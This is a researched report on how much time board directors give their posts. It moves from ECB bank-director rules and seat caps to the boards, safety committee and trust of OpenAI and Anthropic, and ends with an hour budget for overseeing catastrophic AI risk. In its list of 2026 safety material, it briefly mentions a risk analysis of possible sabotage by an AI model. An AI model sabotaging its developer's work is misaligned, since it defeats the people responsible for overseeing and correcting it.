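The ECB may ask for more information if a director holds many posts, even when the number is within the legal cap, and approval is not guaranteed.

Besides the list of posts and hours, the bank files its own estimate of the time the role needs, which the ECB can compare with the director's estimate. It also states which posts benefit from merged counting, how long the appointment lasts and where the director's posts overlap. If a post does not count because the organisation is non-commercial, the bank may have to describe what the organisation does.

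The ECB's guide sets out a first check for warning signs:

- The director's total workload is high, or some posts benefit from merged counting or do not count.
- The director offers fewer days than directors of comparable banks, or than colleagues in the same role.
- The chair offers fewer days than ordinary members.
- The figures contradict an earlier application by the same person.
- The director has a poor attendance record.

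None of these leads automatically to a refusal, but any remaining doubt leads to a detailed assessment. The director with nine posts would probably get one, because five of the posts count as two and another two do not count at all. Suppose the director declares 60 days a year at bank A, ten at each of B, C, D and E, 34 each at the retailer and the software company, and five each at the charity and the club. The total is 178 days, although only four seats count toward the cap.

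In the detailed assessment, the ECB considers the bank, the post and the person. Directors need more time if the bank is new, absorbing an acquisition or carrying out a recovery plan. They need less if the bank is small and has a simple business, or if it is winding down without major lawsuits or state aid. Chairing a committee adds work, while sitting on the boards of several similar subsidiaries may save time.

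The ECB also accepts that a director with long experience of the bank may need less time. If a new director needs training, the ECB deducts that time from the days the director offers, especially in the first year. A director who offers 28 days and needs 8 for training has 20 left for the board's work. The same reasoning would apply to a non-specialist who joins the board of a technology company.

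### Keeping time free for a crisis

The bank must also confirm that the director has spare time for busy periods, such as a merger, a restructuring or a crisis. The ECB's guide does not specify how much.

For many directors, the reserve is probably small. The average bank non-executive declares 195.5 days of work a year across all posts, which leaves about 45 in a working year of 240 days. If a crisis tripled the average 28 days spent on the bank, the director would need 56 more. Some could work weekends or postpone other duties, but the reserve alone would not cover the crisis, let alone simultaneous crises at two companies. Directors only have to confirm on the form that the reserve exists, so it is easy to promise.

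### One in five, then under 10%

When the ECB has concerns, it can approve the director but attach provisions, which may be conditions, obligations or recommendations. A condition might require the director to give up another post. In 2018, about one in five non-executives received a provision about time. In 2024, less than 10% of all the provisions the ECB imposed were about time.

The 2018 figure is a share of directors, while the 2024 figure is a share of provisions, which also deal with matters such as conflicts of interest and gender balance. The lower 2024 figure therefore doesn't show that the problem has halved.

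Suppose the ECB assessed 1,000 non-executives in 2024, 9% of the provisions it imposed concerned time, and each of those went to a different director. If it imposed 400 provisions, 36 concerned time, and 3.6% of directors had one, far below the one in five in 2018. If it imposed 2,500, 225 concerned time, and 22.5% of directors had one, slightly more than in 2018.

The rate could have stayed at one in five only if the ECB had imposed more than two provisions for every non-executive it assessed. That seems unlikely, so provisions about time probably did become less common, though the figures do not show by how much. This may be because directors had more time, banks learned what to write on the form, or the ECB objected less often.

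### Checking directors after they start

When a director is appointed, the days they will give are only a forecast, so the bank has to keep checking. In draft guidelines, the EU's securities markets authority (ESMA) and EBA (2026) say that banks should write down how much time each position needs and monitor whether directors give it, using signs such as preparation, attendance and active participation in meetings. Banks should also reassess a director who takes on another post that could reduce their time.

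Under the draft, banks should also consider how a board member's long absence affects the others. This fits the evidence that a director's death leaves more work for the rest of the committee. The EBA (2026) took comments on the draft until May 25, 2026, and the final version will replace guidelines from 2021.

Banks object to the level of detail. The European Banking Federation (EBF, 2026) warns that the section on time could create a "clocking-in" regime that measures paperwork instead of directors' contributions. It would prefer banks to consider candidates' other commitments when appointing them, and to recognise that some of these commitments build expertise and may reduce the time a director needs to do the job well.

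The point about expertise is reasonable, but a check at appointment would miss the events that seem to do the most measurable harm, such as an illness or trouble at the director's main employer. Recording hours might miss these too. Requiring directors to report major changes in their workload would be less burdensome and more useful than requiring timesheets.

The EU has also brought forward some checks in countries where supervisors assess directors only after they have started. Under the revised directive, large banks there must apply at least 30 working days before an executive director or the chair takes up the post, according to Huertas, Wilkowski and Baumann's *EBA and ESMA consultation on revised joint Guidelines on the suitability assessment*. This requirement does not cover ordinary non-executives. The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2026) would set the minimum content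 of the questionnaire, CV and internal assessment that large banks submit.

Suitability rules also cover what directors know. The draft by ESMA and EBA says the board as a whole should understand information technology and security, including the requirements of the EU's AI Act. It also says enough members should know each subject for the board to discuss a decision, so a single expert would not be enough.

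### Caps and minimum days elsewhere

Outside banking, most rules limit seats, and their strictness varies a lot.

| Place | Whom it covers | Limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Supervisory board members | Ten seats | Law |
| Germany | Supervisory board members of listed companies | Five listed seats outside the group, or two for serving executives of listed companies | Code, comply or explain |
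| India | All directors | 20 companies, at most ten of them public | Law |
| India | Directors of listed companies | Seven listed companies | Securities regulator's rule |
| Hong Kong | Independent directors | Six companies listed in Hong Kong | Listing rule, with a transition until 2028 |
| Mainland China | Independent directors | Three listed companies, and at least 15 days a year on site at each | Securities regulator's rule |
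| Britain | Some non-executives at major banks | At least 30 to 36 days a year | Recommendation from 2009 |
| United States | Audit committee members at companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange | No cap, but the board must justify more than three audit committees | Listing rule |

The legal cap applies to German companies that must have a supervisory board, which is a separate board made up entirely of non-executives. Chairing a board counts double, so someone who chairs five boards has reached the limit. For an executive of a parent company, up to five seats at its subsidiaries do not count. At the 275 hours a year estimated earlier for a seat at a large listed company, ten seats would take 2,750 hours, or about 69 forty-hour weeks. Many German seats need less time than that, but the cap still restrains only extreme cases. The lower limits are in the 2022 German Corporate Governance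 Code, and companies may depart from them if they explain why.

India also limits the managing director of a listed company to three independent directorships at other listed companies. A company law bill would add to the duties of independent directors, according to Business Standard's *Wanted, a fit and proper director* (2026). European bank supervisors also use the phrase "fit and proper" for their suitability test.

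Hong Kong's cap took effect in July 2025. Existing directors with too many seats have until their company's first annual meeting after June 2028 to comply. The cap counts only companies listed in Hong Kong, so a director could hold six seats there and others in London or New York.

China's 2023 rules cut the number of listed companies at which a person can normally be an independent director from five to three, and require at least 15 days a year on site at each. At eight hours a day, that is 120 hours, less than half of what directors of large listed companies elsewhere report. Reading papers at home does not count towards the 15 days. A company can check whether a director was on site more easily than it can check hours of preparation, but being on site does not show that the director asked good questions.

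In Britain, the review of bank governance that Sir David Walker led after the financial crisis recommended that appointment letters for several of a major bank's non-executives specify at least 30 to 36 days a year. That is well below the 52.7 days that directors of the euro area's largest banks now declare, and amounts to 240 to 288 hours at eight hours a day. The British corporate governance code sets no minimum time, but recommends that full-time executive directors take on no more than one non-executive seat at a FTSE 100 company (one of the 100 largest on the London market).

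The United States has no general cap on how many boards a director may sit on. If a member of a company's audit committee sits on the audit committees of more than three public companies, the New York Stock Exchange requires the company's board to decide whether this impairs the director's work and to publish its decision. Nasdaq, where Alphabet and Microsoft list their shares, has no equivalent rule.

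### Did the rules change behaviour?

The best evidence, though weak, is that bank directors have been declaring more days to the ECB, a rise that Hennes and colleagues attribute partly to stricter checks.

But directors did not cut their other commitments. The average number of posts rose from 3.9 to 4.0, and from 4.4 to 4.6 for chairs. Total declared time rose from 173 to 195.5 days, and time for everything except the bank rose from about 151 to about 168 days. The bank's share of the total increased only from 13% to 14%.

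So directors were either spending more time on all their work or reporting more time for the same work. If the checks had pushed overstretched directors to give up other work, we would expect the time spent on it to fall. The two samples cover different directors, though, which may explain some of the change.

The figures are weak evidence about the seat cap itself, because it was in force before the first report. A better test would compare banks just above and just below the size at which a country classes a bank as significant. Directors on either side should be similar, but only those above the line face the cap. Researchers could then see whether directors above it hold fewer posts, and whether their banks take fewer risks. They would also need to count posts exempt from the cap, in case directors had replaced commercial seats with those.

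### The cost of a smaller pool

A cap also limits how many boards an experienced person can serve on. The EBF argues that the suitability rules as a whole make it harder for banks to recruit the varied and skilled people they need, though it does not single out the seat cap. It objects, for example, to a proposed three-year gap before a bank's former executive can become its chair or a non-executive director. Former executives may be too close to the managers they worked with, but they need the least time to learn the business.

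A cap on board seats may put little strain on the pool of directors as a whole. Suppose 1,000 directors hold 1,680 seats, of whom 40 hold six each and the other 960 hold 1.5 on average. A cap of four seats per director would free 80 seats, or about 5% of the total. One in 12 of the other directors could fill them by taking one more seat each.

The cap does much more harm if the busiest directors have a rare skill. If those 40 directors included the only 20 people able to judge a certain kind of risk, the 20 could serve 120 boards without the cap and 80 with it. Forty boards would lose their only specialist. The other 80 would get more of their specialist's time, since someone with 1,200 hours a year could give four boards 300 hours each instead of six boards 200 hours each. Whether the cap helps overall depends on how much a specialist can do in 200 hours, and on whether the 40 boards can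 train or recruit someone else.

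## What else do the directors of frontier AI developers do?

Most directors of frontier AI developers have another demanding job. Eighteen people outside management sit on the board of OpenAI or Anthropic, on the board of the charity that controls OpenAI, or on the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors. At least 12 of them have a main job elsewhere, and several of those 12 are chief executives. The counts of board seats that investors use to judge directors' workloads include very little of this work.

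OpenAI and Anthropic are the most useful cases because both have given outsiders a formal role in safety.

### Who oversees OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has two boards. The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that controls the business, OpenAI Group, and appoints all its directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, except for Zico Kolter, who attends without a vote. The Foundation has since added three directors. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards, while Paul Christiano attends the Group's board without a vote.

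Anthropic's board has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes who held them in early October 2026. Common shareholders had elected two directors, the siblings and co-founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected one. The other four seats belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who hold a special share and are not directors themselves.

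The table lists everyone outside management. The list of Anthropic's directors is as of October 7, 2026, and the list of its trustees is as of October 21. Some of the OpenAI entries rely on an organisation chart that Palazzolo and Muppidi compiled for The Information in November 2025.

| Person | Role | Main job or background, and other known posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair of both OpenAI boards | Co-founder of the AI company Sierra |
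| Adam D'Angelo | Both OpenAI boards, safety committee | Chief executive of Quora |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Both OpenAI boards | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation |
| Paul Nakasone | Both OpenAI boards, safety committee | Retired US Army general, former head of US Cyber Command |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Both OpenAI boards | Founder of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners |
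| Nicole Seligman | Both OpenAI boards, safety committee | Former general counsel of Sony |
| David Vélez | Both OpenAI boards | Founder, chair and chief executive of Nubank, a listed bank |
| Robin Vince | Both OpenAI boards | Chair and chief executive of BNY, a listed bank; boards of a hospital and an arts center |
| Zico Kolter | OpenAI Foundation board, chair of safety committee | Professor and department head at Carnegie Mellon University; posts at Gray Swan AI and Bosch |
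| Paul Christiano | OpenAI Foundation board, safety committee | Adviser at a US government AI testing center; founder of the Alignment Research Center |
| Reed Hastings | Anthropic director, elected by the trust | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | Anthropic director, elected by the trust | Former finance chief of Microsoft; director of Commonwealth Fusion Systems |
| Vas Narasimhan | Anthropic director, elected by the trust | Chief executive of Novartis, a listed drug company |
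| Yasmin Razavi | Anthropic director, elected by investors | Partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Chair of Anthropic's trust | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative |
| Richard Fontaine | Anthropic trustee | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
| Ben Bernanke | Anthropic trustee | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve |
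| Christopher Stubbs | Anthropic trustee | Professor of physics and astronomy at Harvard; member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government |

The totals below count Ogunlesi as still working. They are minimums because some people described by a former job may also have a current one.

| Body | Members outside management | Main job elsewhere | Chief executive of a listed company |
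|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| OpenAI Group board | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| OpenAI safety committee | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic board | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Anthropic trust | 4 | 3 | 0 |

### Why seat counts show almost nothing

None of the 18 clearly counts as a busy director, and none clearly breaches the ISS limits. Taylor has the best-documented extra seat. An undated BTW Media profile describes him as a director of Shopify, a listed company. The same profile calls Seligman a corporate director, so she may hold other seats. All these counts are minimums, because companies choose which posts to mention when they announce an appointment.

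ISS would count only one of Vince's boards, BNY's, because it is the only one with listed shares. Besides running BNY, he sits on the boards of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group, the Hospital for Special Surgery and the Perelman Performing Arts Center, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He is also on an advisory board to Singapore's central bank and belongs to four American business groups.

Since Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, a seat on its board has counted towards the limits on listed board seats, although the work probably did not change much immediately. Narasimhan now has one outside listed seat, and ISS would accept two.

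Even if an Anthropic director exceeded a limit, outside shareholders could do little about it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, the trust alone elects a majority of the seats. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes for the rest, so it can outvote all other investors combined if a majority of the founders agree on how to vote.

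### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee has had strong formal powers since September 2024, when OpenAI changed it from a group that only made recommendations into an independent one that could supervise safety evaluations and delay launches (Fortune, 2024). In October 2025, OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, who was reviewing its plan to restructure. The memorandum gives the committee explicit authority to halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Kolter said this largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

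The committee does not routinely decide on releases, however. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a group of staff assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then makes the decision. The committee can overrule that decision, but only if its members learn in time that something is wrong, so the usefulness of this power depends on how closely five part-time people follow the company's work.

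The memorandum helps by giving Kolter the right to attend all meetings of the Group's board and to see the information the board gets about safety decisions, according to Fortune (2025). This information comes from managers, so he may need other sources to find out what they leave out. The right also adds meetings and reading to his other duties, since he must follow the business as closely as a voting director would.

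Kolter's other posts are substantial. Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, a biography for a 2025 conference, describes him as head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, co-founder and chief technical adviser of the AI security company Gray Swan AI, and a chief expert at the engineering company Bosch. Many American universities let professors spend about one day a week on outside work, or roughly 400 hours a year. A professor under that rule who split the time evenly among three outside posts would have about 140 hours for each, half of what directors of large listed companies typically report, and Kolter also chairs a committee. He may well have a more generous arrangement with the university, or do some of this work outside normal hours.

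Christiano joined in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and now advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. D'Angelo runs Quora. Nakasone and Seligman have retired from their best-known jobs but sit on both the Group's and the Foundation's boards.

The OpenAI Foundation also takes up its directors' time. They have to oversee the grants of an organization whose 26% stake in the business was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Taylor called it "one of the best-resourced philanthropic organizations ever", according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Five of the directors also serve on the safety committee.

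### Anthropic's trust and its empty chairs

The trust's main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. Trustees also advise the company's leaders but have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Trustees therefore probably need less time than directors, with one exception. Anthropic sometimes justifies going ahead with a model largely by arguing that it adds little to the risks other developers already create. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that both the board and the trust must then approve the company's risk report.

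Vacancies have weakened the trust's hold on the board. In April 2026 the trust appointed Narasimhan, which gave its directors a majority. In May, Jay Kreps gave up one of the trust's seats, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The seat was still empty on October 7. For more than four months, the trust had appointed only three of the six sitting directors, and the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. Anthropic promises the trust a majority of the *authorized* seats in its prospectus, which is a majority of votes only if the trust keeps its seats filled.

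The trust was also one short of its intended five members in October, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Bernanke had joined in July and Stubbs the week of Kahn's article. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee since January, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Half the trustees were therefore new while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The search for another trustee and another director also takes time from the trust's other work.

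### What the companies disclose about hours

OpenAI's description of its structure and its announcements of the three newest directors do not include the safety committee's hours, number of meetings, fees or staff. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well such a company is governed, because it does not have to disclose much.

One useful exception is Form 990, the yearly tax return on which American charities, including the OpenAI Foundation, must estimate each director's average weekly hours. Five hours a week would mean 260 hours a year. These are the charity's own estimates, though, and they do not separate committee work from the rest. Returns also appear long after the year they cover, so the public will probably not see the hours for 2026 before late 2027.

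Anthropic says its trustees hold no shares in the company and receive pay only for their time and service. This matters more for their independence than for how many hours they work. Paying them for their time could make extra hours less of a sacrifice, depending on the rate and on how busy they already are.

Listed companies have to publish more. Each year Alphabet and Meta must report how often their boards and committees met, which directors attended poorly, and what each director earned. Anthropic will have to do the same now that it is listed. But the rules do not require companies to report how many hours directors work, and they do not cover Anthropic's trustees, who are not directors.

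### Too little time, conflicts of interest and too little expertise

Critics of directors with outside jobs often worry about different problems, and solving one can leave the others unsolved or make them worse.

The clearest concern about Vince and Vélez is that they have too little time. Vélez's bank has 135 million customers and has just won conditional approval to open a national bank in the United States, so he will probably be busier than usual. Both directors would probably put a crisis at their own bank ahead of one at OpenAI, and the two could happen at once. For example, if criminals used an AI model to attack banks, both would have urgent work at their own companies in the same week OpenAI's board needed them.

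A conflict of interest gives a director a reason to favor one outcome, however much time the director has. Aprill points out that many Foundation directors also sit on the board of the business, where "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Outside jobs can create conflicts too. Taylor's company sells products built on AI, and Kolter's security company may want AI developers as customers. While advising Harvard on generative AI, Stubbs helped the university get access to Anthropic's Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). He left that role shortly before becoming a trustee, but still sits on a Harvard committee on generative AI. None of this shows that any of them has acted improperly.

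OpenAI has done the most to limit conflicts of interest. Kolter and Christiano have no vote on the Group's board, so they have no formal duty to its shareholders. When the Group's directors make decisions about safety, they may consider only OpenAI's mission. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) regards that rule as the most important of the 20 concessions won by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. But these rules do not give anyone more time. To avoid a conflict in his government job, Christiano will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there. These were a large part of his work, so his move strengthens OpenAI's committee but somewhat weakens the public body that tests OpenAI's models.

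The main criticism of Anthropic's trust is that its trustees have too little expertise. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, presented the trustees as experts in AI and ethics. The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a security think tank, an economist and an astrophysicist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. That seems a fair description, but it is less damaging than it sounds because trustees mostly choose directors, which calls for judgement about people. The criticism is stronger when they have to approve a risk report, because they need to understand the technical argument or find someone independent who can explain it.

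OpenAI's committee is stronger here because two of its members, including Christiano, do research on AI safety, so it does not depend on a single expert.

Bernanke and Kolter show why it helps to keep the three problems separate. Bernanke has left public office and holds no Anthropic shares, so the doubt about him is whether he knows enough about AI. Nobody doubts that Kolter knows enough about AI, but he may not have enough time. With twice as many hours, Bernanke could learn more about AI but would still depend on others for technical judgements. Training Kolter would only take up more of his time.

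### The case for directors with other jobs

A working researcher knows things that a retired one may not, because AI methods change within months. A professor who still runs experiments can tell, for example, whether a safety test measures what its designers think it does. Carnegie Mellon and a government testing center are among the few places outside the developers where people do this work full-time. A rule against demanding outside jobs would have excluded both of the committee's safety researchers unless they gave up those jobs.

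Outside work also gives directors information that managers do not control. Stubbs, for example, says he uses AI tools in his research every day. But confidentiality limits how much a director can pass on, and Christiano may not work on model evaluations at all in his government post.

The strongest argument for directors having other jobs is that a director who earns a living elsewhere can afford to lose the seat. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, and he was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. An independent review found that they had acted because trust had broken down, not because of safety concerns. Still, the episode shows that directors who confront a popular chief executive can lose their seats, and a director who depended on the company for a salary would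 have had more to lose.

An outside job does not guarantee this kind of independence. Cuéllar was a professor at Stanford while he was a trustee, and still left to work for Anthropic. There is no sign that the prospect of a job there influenced him as a trustee, but others may now see the trust as a possible route to a senior job. A director's main employer can also depend on the developer, as a customer or supplier, in which case the outside salary itself makes the director less independent.

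These advantages support having an outside career more than having a full-time job. A professor who went half-time could keep a laboratory running and still have about 1,000 hours a year for a safety committee, but someone would have to replace half the salary. If the business paid, the professor would depend on it more. The OpenAI Foundation could pay instead from its own money, though most of its wealth is shares in the business.

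The argument is weakest for chief executives of large companies. Vélez and Vince have experience running regulated banks, and Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, which is useful for a developer that has to manage serious risks. But neither man can easily take half the year off, and neither does technical work on AI that a board seat would interrupt. Judging by its announcements, OpenAI has not put either of them on the safety committee, which seems sensible. As board members of the business, they still vote on its decisions and on who sits on the board.

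## How many hours would overseeing a frontier AI developer's catastrophic risks take?

We estimate that a director who reads a leading developer's main safety documents in full, discusses them and follows up on them would need roughly 270 hours a year, on top of ordinary board work. We based this mostly on Anthropic's record in 2026. The estimate falls to about 75 hours for a director who reads only summaries in a fairly quiet year, and rises to about 700 for one who reads slowly in a year with many releases and incidents. Many of the inputs are guesses, because developers do not have to publish how long their directors spend on safety.

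### What reached Anthropic's board in 2026

A year of oversight is easiest to count at Anthropic because the company publishes dated versions of its safety framework. The July 8 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also sets out what the board receives. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then send their decision, the risk report and their colleagues' criticisms of it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

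The board must approve any change to the policy and any risk report that relies mainly on comparisons with other developers. It learns of the other decisions after managers have made them.

The year's safety material included at least the following:

- Anthropic launched four major models. Anthropic (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6 in a log of policy updates, Mythos Preview followed in April, and Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 came later.
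- Five versions of the safety framework took effect between February 24 and July 8, and the first of them was a complete rewrite.
- Anthropic published general risk reports in February and August. The policy requires one every three to six months, so a year can bring two to four.
- It also published separate risk analyses of single models, including one on sabotage by Opus 4.6 in February and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview in April.
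- METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the February risk report. The policy also requires an outside review of Anthropic's procedures about once a year.
- The board was due four quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy.
- The August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's commentary. Anthropic had not noticed the gap before.
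- Anthropic slowed its work at least twice. Fortune (2026) reported "temporary pace changes" in early September, and a longer delay followed in November.

The November delay shows how much work a single decision can create. On November 30, Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that someone would need to steal to copy it.

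*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models.

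Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. To oversee this, a board would have to understand the reasons for the delay, agree on what counts as satisfactory progress, and check in January whether the company had made it. Anthropic also listed its shares that November, and a listing is one of the busiest times for any board.

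### What the law requires of directors

California, New York and the European Union all have rules on the most advanced AI models. None of them sets a number of hours that directors must spend on oversight, and only some mention the board.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe "internal governance practices" for putting it into effect, but the company decides who runs them, and that clause does not mention the board. The law's whistleblower provisions require a large developer to let staff report dangers anonymously and to share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

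That gives directors information but doesn't specify what they should do with it. However, directors of a company incorporated in Delaware might breach the *Caremark* duty described earlier if they ignored a serious warning in one of these reports.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, required developers to make senior personnel responsible for compliance and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it gave the board no task of its own. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law.

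The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to imposing a duty on the board. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers assign oversight of systemic risk to "the management body in its supervisory function" or to another suitable independent body. At a company with a single board, that would usually mean the non-executive directors or one of their committees. Management bodies should also monitor whether the people responsible for risk have enough resources.

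OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, divides these duties between two bodies. The directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, while the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation has the power to halt a release. OpenAI presents important changes to the framework to both bodies "for oversight", whereas Anthropic's board has to approve changes to its policy. OpenAI also reassesses the framework at least once a year and decides every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating.

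These rules give directors a few more tasks each year, but most overlap with what developers already do. For example, Anthropic's quarterly updates on staff reports fit the schedule California sets.

### How long the documents are

The Mythos Preview system card is 244 pages long, according to *Overview*, an online guide to it. Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The framework documents are much shorter.

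Adults read ordinary non-fiction at about 240 words a minute. A dense page has 400 to 500 words, so two minutes a page leaves no time to stop and think. Three minutes would suit a careful reader who already knows the vocabulary, and five is the earlier estimate for a director who is not a specialist.

| Document | Pages | Hours at 2 minutes a page | At 3 minutes | At 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
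| Mythos Preview system card | 244 | 8.1 | 12.2 | 20.3 |
| August 2026 risk report | 186 | 6.2 | 9.3 | 15.5 |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | 21 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | 20 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

A document's length is a poor guide to how much thought it needs. The July version of Anthropic's policy is only 21 pages long, but it changed the definition of an important threshold, the point at which AI automates AI research. Under the new wording, a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress stays constant or slows, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the start of runaway acceleration.

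A board that approved the new definition was also deciding when Anthropic must commission an external review, which is required if a risk report covers a model past this threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would need. The same update let Anthropic share unredacted risk reports with as few as 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance received them. A director could read the document in an hour and still need several more to decide whether to agree with the changes.

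### The time budget

The budget adds up the hours for each kind of item, then adds time for learning and a reserve for crises:

hours = sum of [number per year × (reading + meeting + follow-up)] + learning + crisis reserve

Reading time is the number of pages times the minutes per page. Meeting time is the part of a board or committee meeting spent on the item. Follow-up covers calling staff, questioning outside experts and checking that managers did what they promised.

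For a model release in the middle case, we assume a system card of 200 pages, because cards for less capable models are probably shorter than the one for Mythos Preview. Reading it at three minutes a page takes ten hours. Two hours of meetings and two of follow-up bring the total to 14 hours per release. We assume six releases a year, because the four models above are a minimum, which brings the annual total to 84 hours.

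The cells in the table follow the formula. The brackets contain reading, meeting and follow-up hours, in that order.

| Item | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases | 4 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 12 | 6 × (10 + 2 + 2) = 84 | 8 × (17 + 3 + 4) = 192 |
| General risk reports | 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8 | 2 × (9 + 3 + 3) = 30 | 4 × (16 + 4 + 5) = 100 |
| Risk analyses of single models | 2 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 2 | 2 × (3 + 1 + 1) = 10 | 4 × (5 + 1 + 2) = 32 |
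| Changes to the safety framework | 5 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 5 | 5 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 15 | 6 × (2 + 2 + 2) = 36 |
| Outside reviews | 1 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 2 | 3 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 12 | 4 × (3 + 2 + 2) = 28 |
| Updates on staff reports | 4 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 4 | 4 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 8 | 4 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 16 |
| Incidents | 2 × (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 4 | 3 × (1 + 2 + 2) = 15 | 6 × (2 + 3 + 3) = 48 |
| Decisions to pause, delay or resume | 2 × (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 4 | 2 × (2 + 4 + 4) = 20 | 4 × (3 + 6 + 6) = 60 |
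| Learning | 16 | 40 | 100 |
| Crisis reserve | 16 | 40 | 100 |
| Total hours | 73 | 274 | 712 |

In the low case, the director reads a summary of about 30 pages for each long document, at two minutes a page. In the middle case, the director reads everything at three minutes a page, and in the high case at five.

The counts of framework changes and general risk reports come from Anthropic's record, as does the length of the August report. The hours for meetings and follow-up and the lengths of the shorter documents are guesses. The number of incidents is the least certain count, because a company may tell its board about problems that it never makes public.

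The middle case also leaves out time for reading a new kind of document. On September 28, OpenAI argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from scores on its work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal the company is working towards. If a committee read 12 of these safety documents a year, at 60 pages each and three minutes a page, that would add 36 hours.

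### How the budget compares with directors' hours

A director on the safety committee must also do the board's ordinary work, including strategy, accounts and appointments. Spencer Stuart's surveys suggest this takes about 130 hours a year, which is the 242 hours that directors of US public companies average, less the 111 hours that two ordinary committee seats take. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different editions of the survey, and it is probably too low for a developer that has just listed its shares.

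| Benchmark | Hours a year | Left after 130 hours of ordinary work | Low case (73) | Middle case (274) | High case (712) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public companies, 242 hours | 242 | 112 | Fits | 162 short | 600 short |
| Euro-area banks, 28 days | 224 | 94 | Fits | 180 short | 618 short |
| Largest euro-area banks, 52.7 days | 422 | 292 | Fits | Fits, with 18 to spare | 420 short |

Including ordinary board work, the middle case comes to 404 hours a year, or about 50 days. Only directors of the largest banks declare that much. The high case comes to 842 hours, or 105 days, almost exactly what the chairs of those banks declare.

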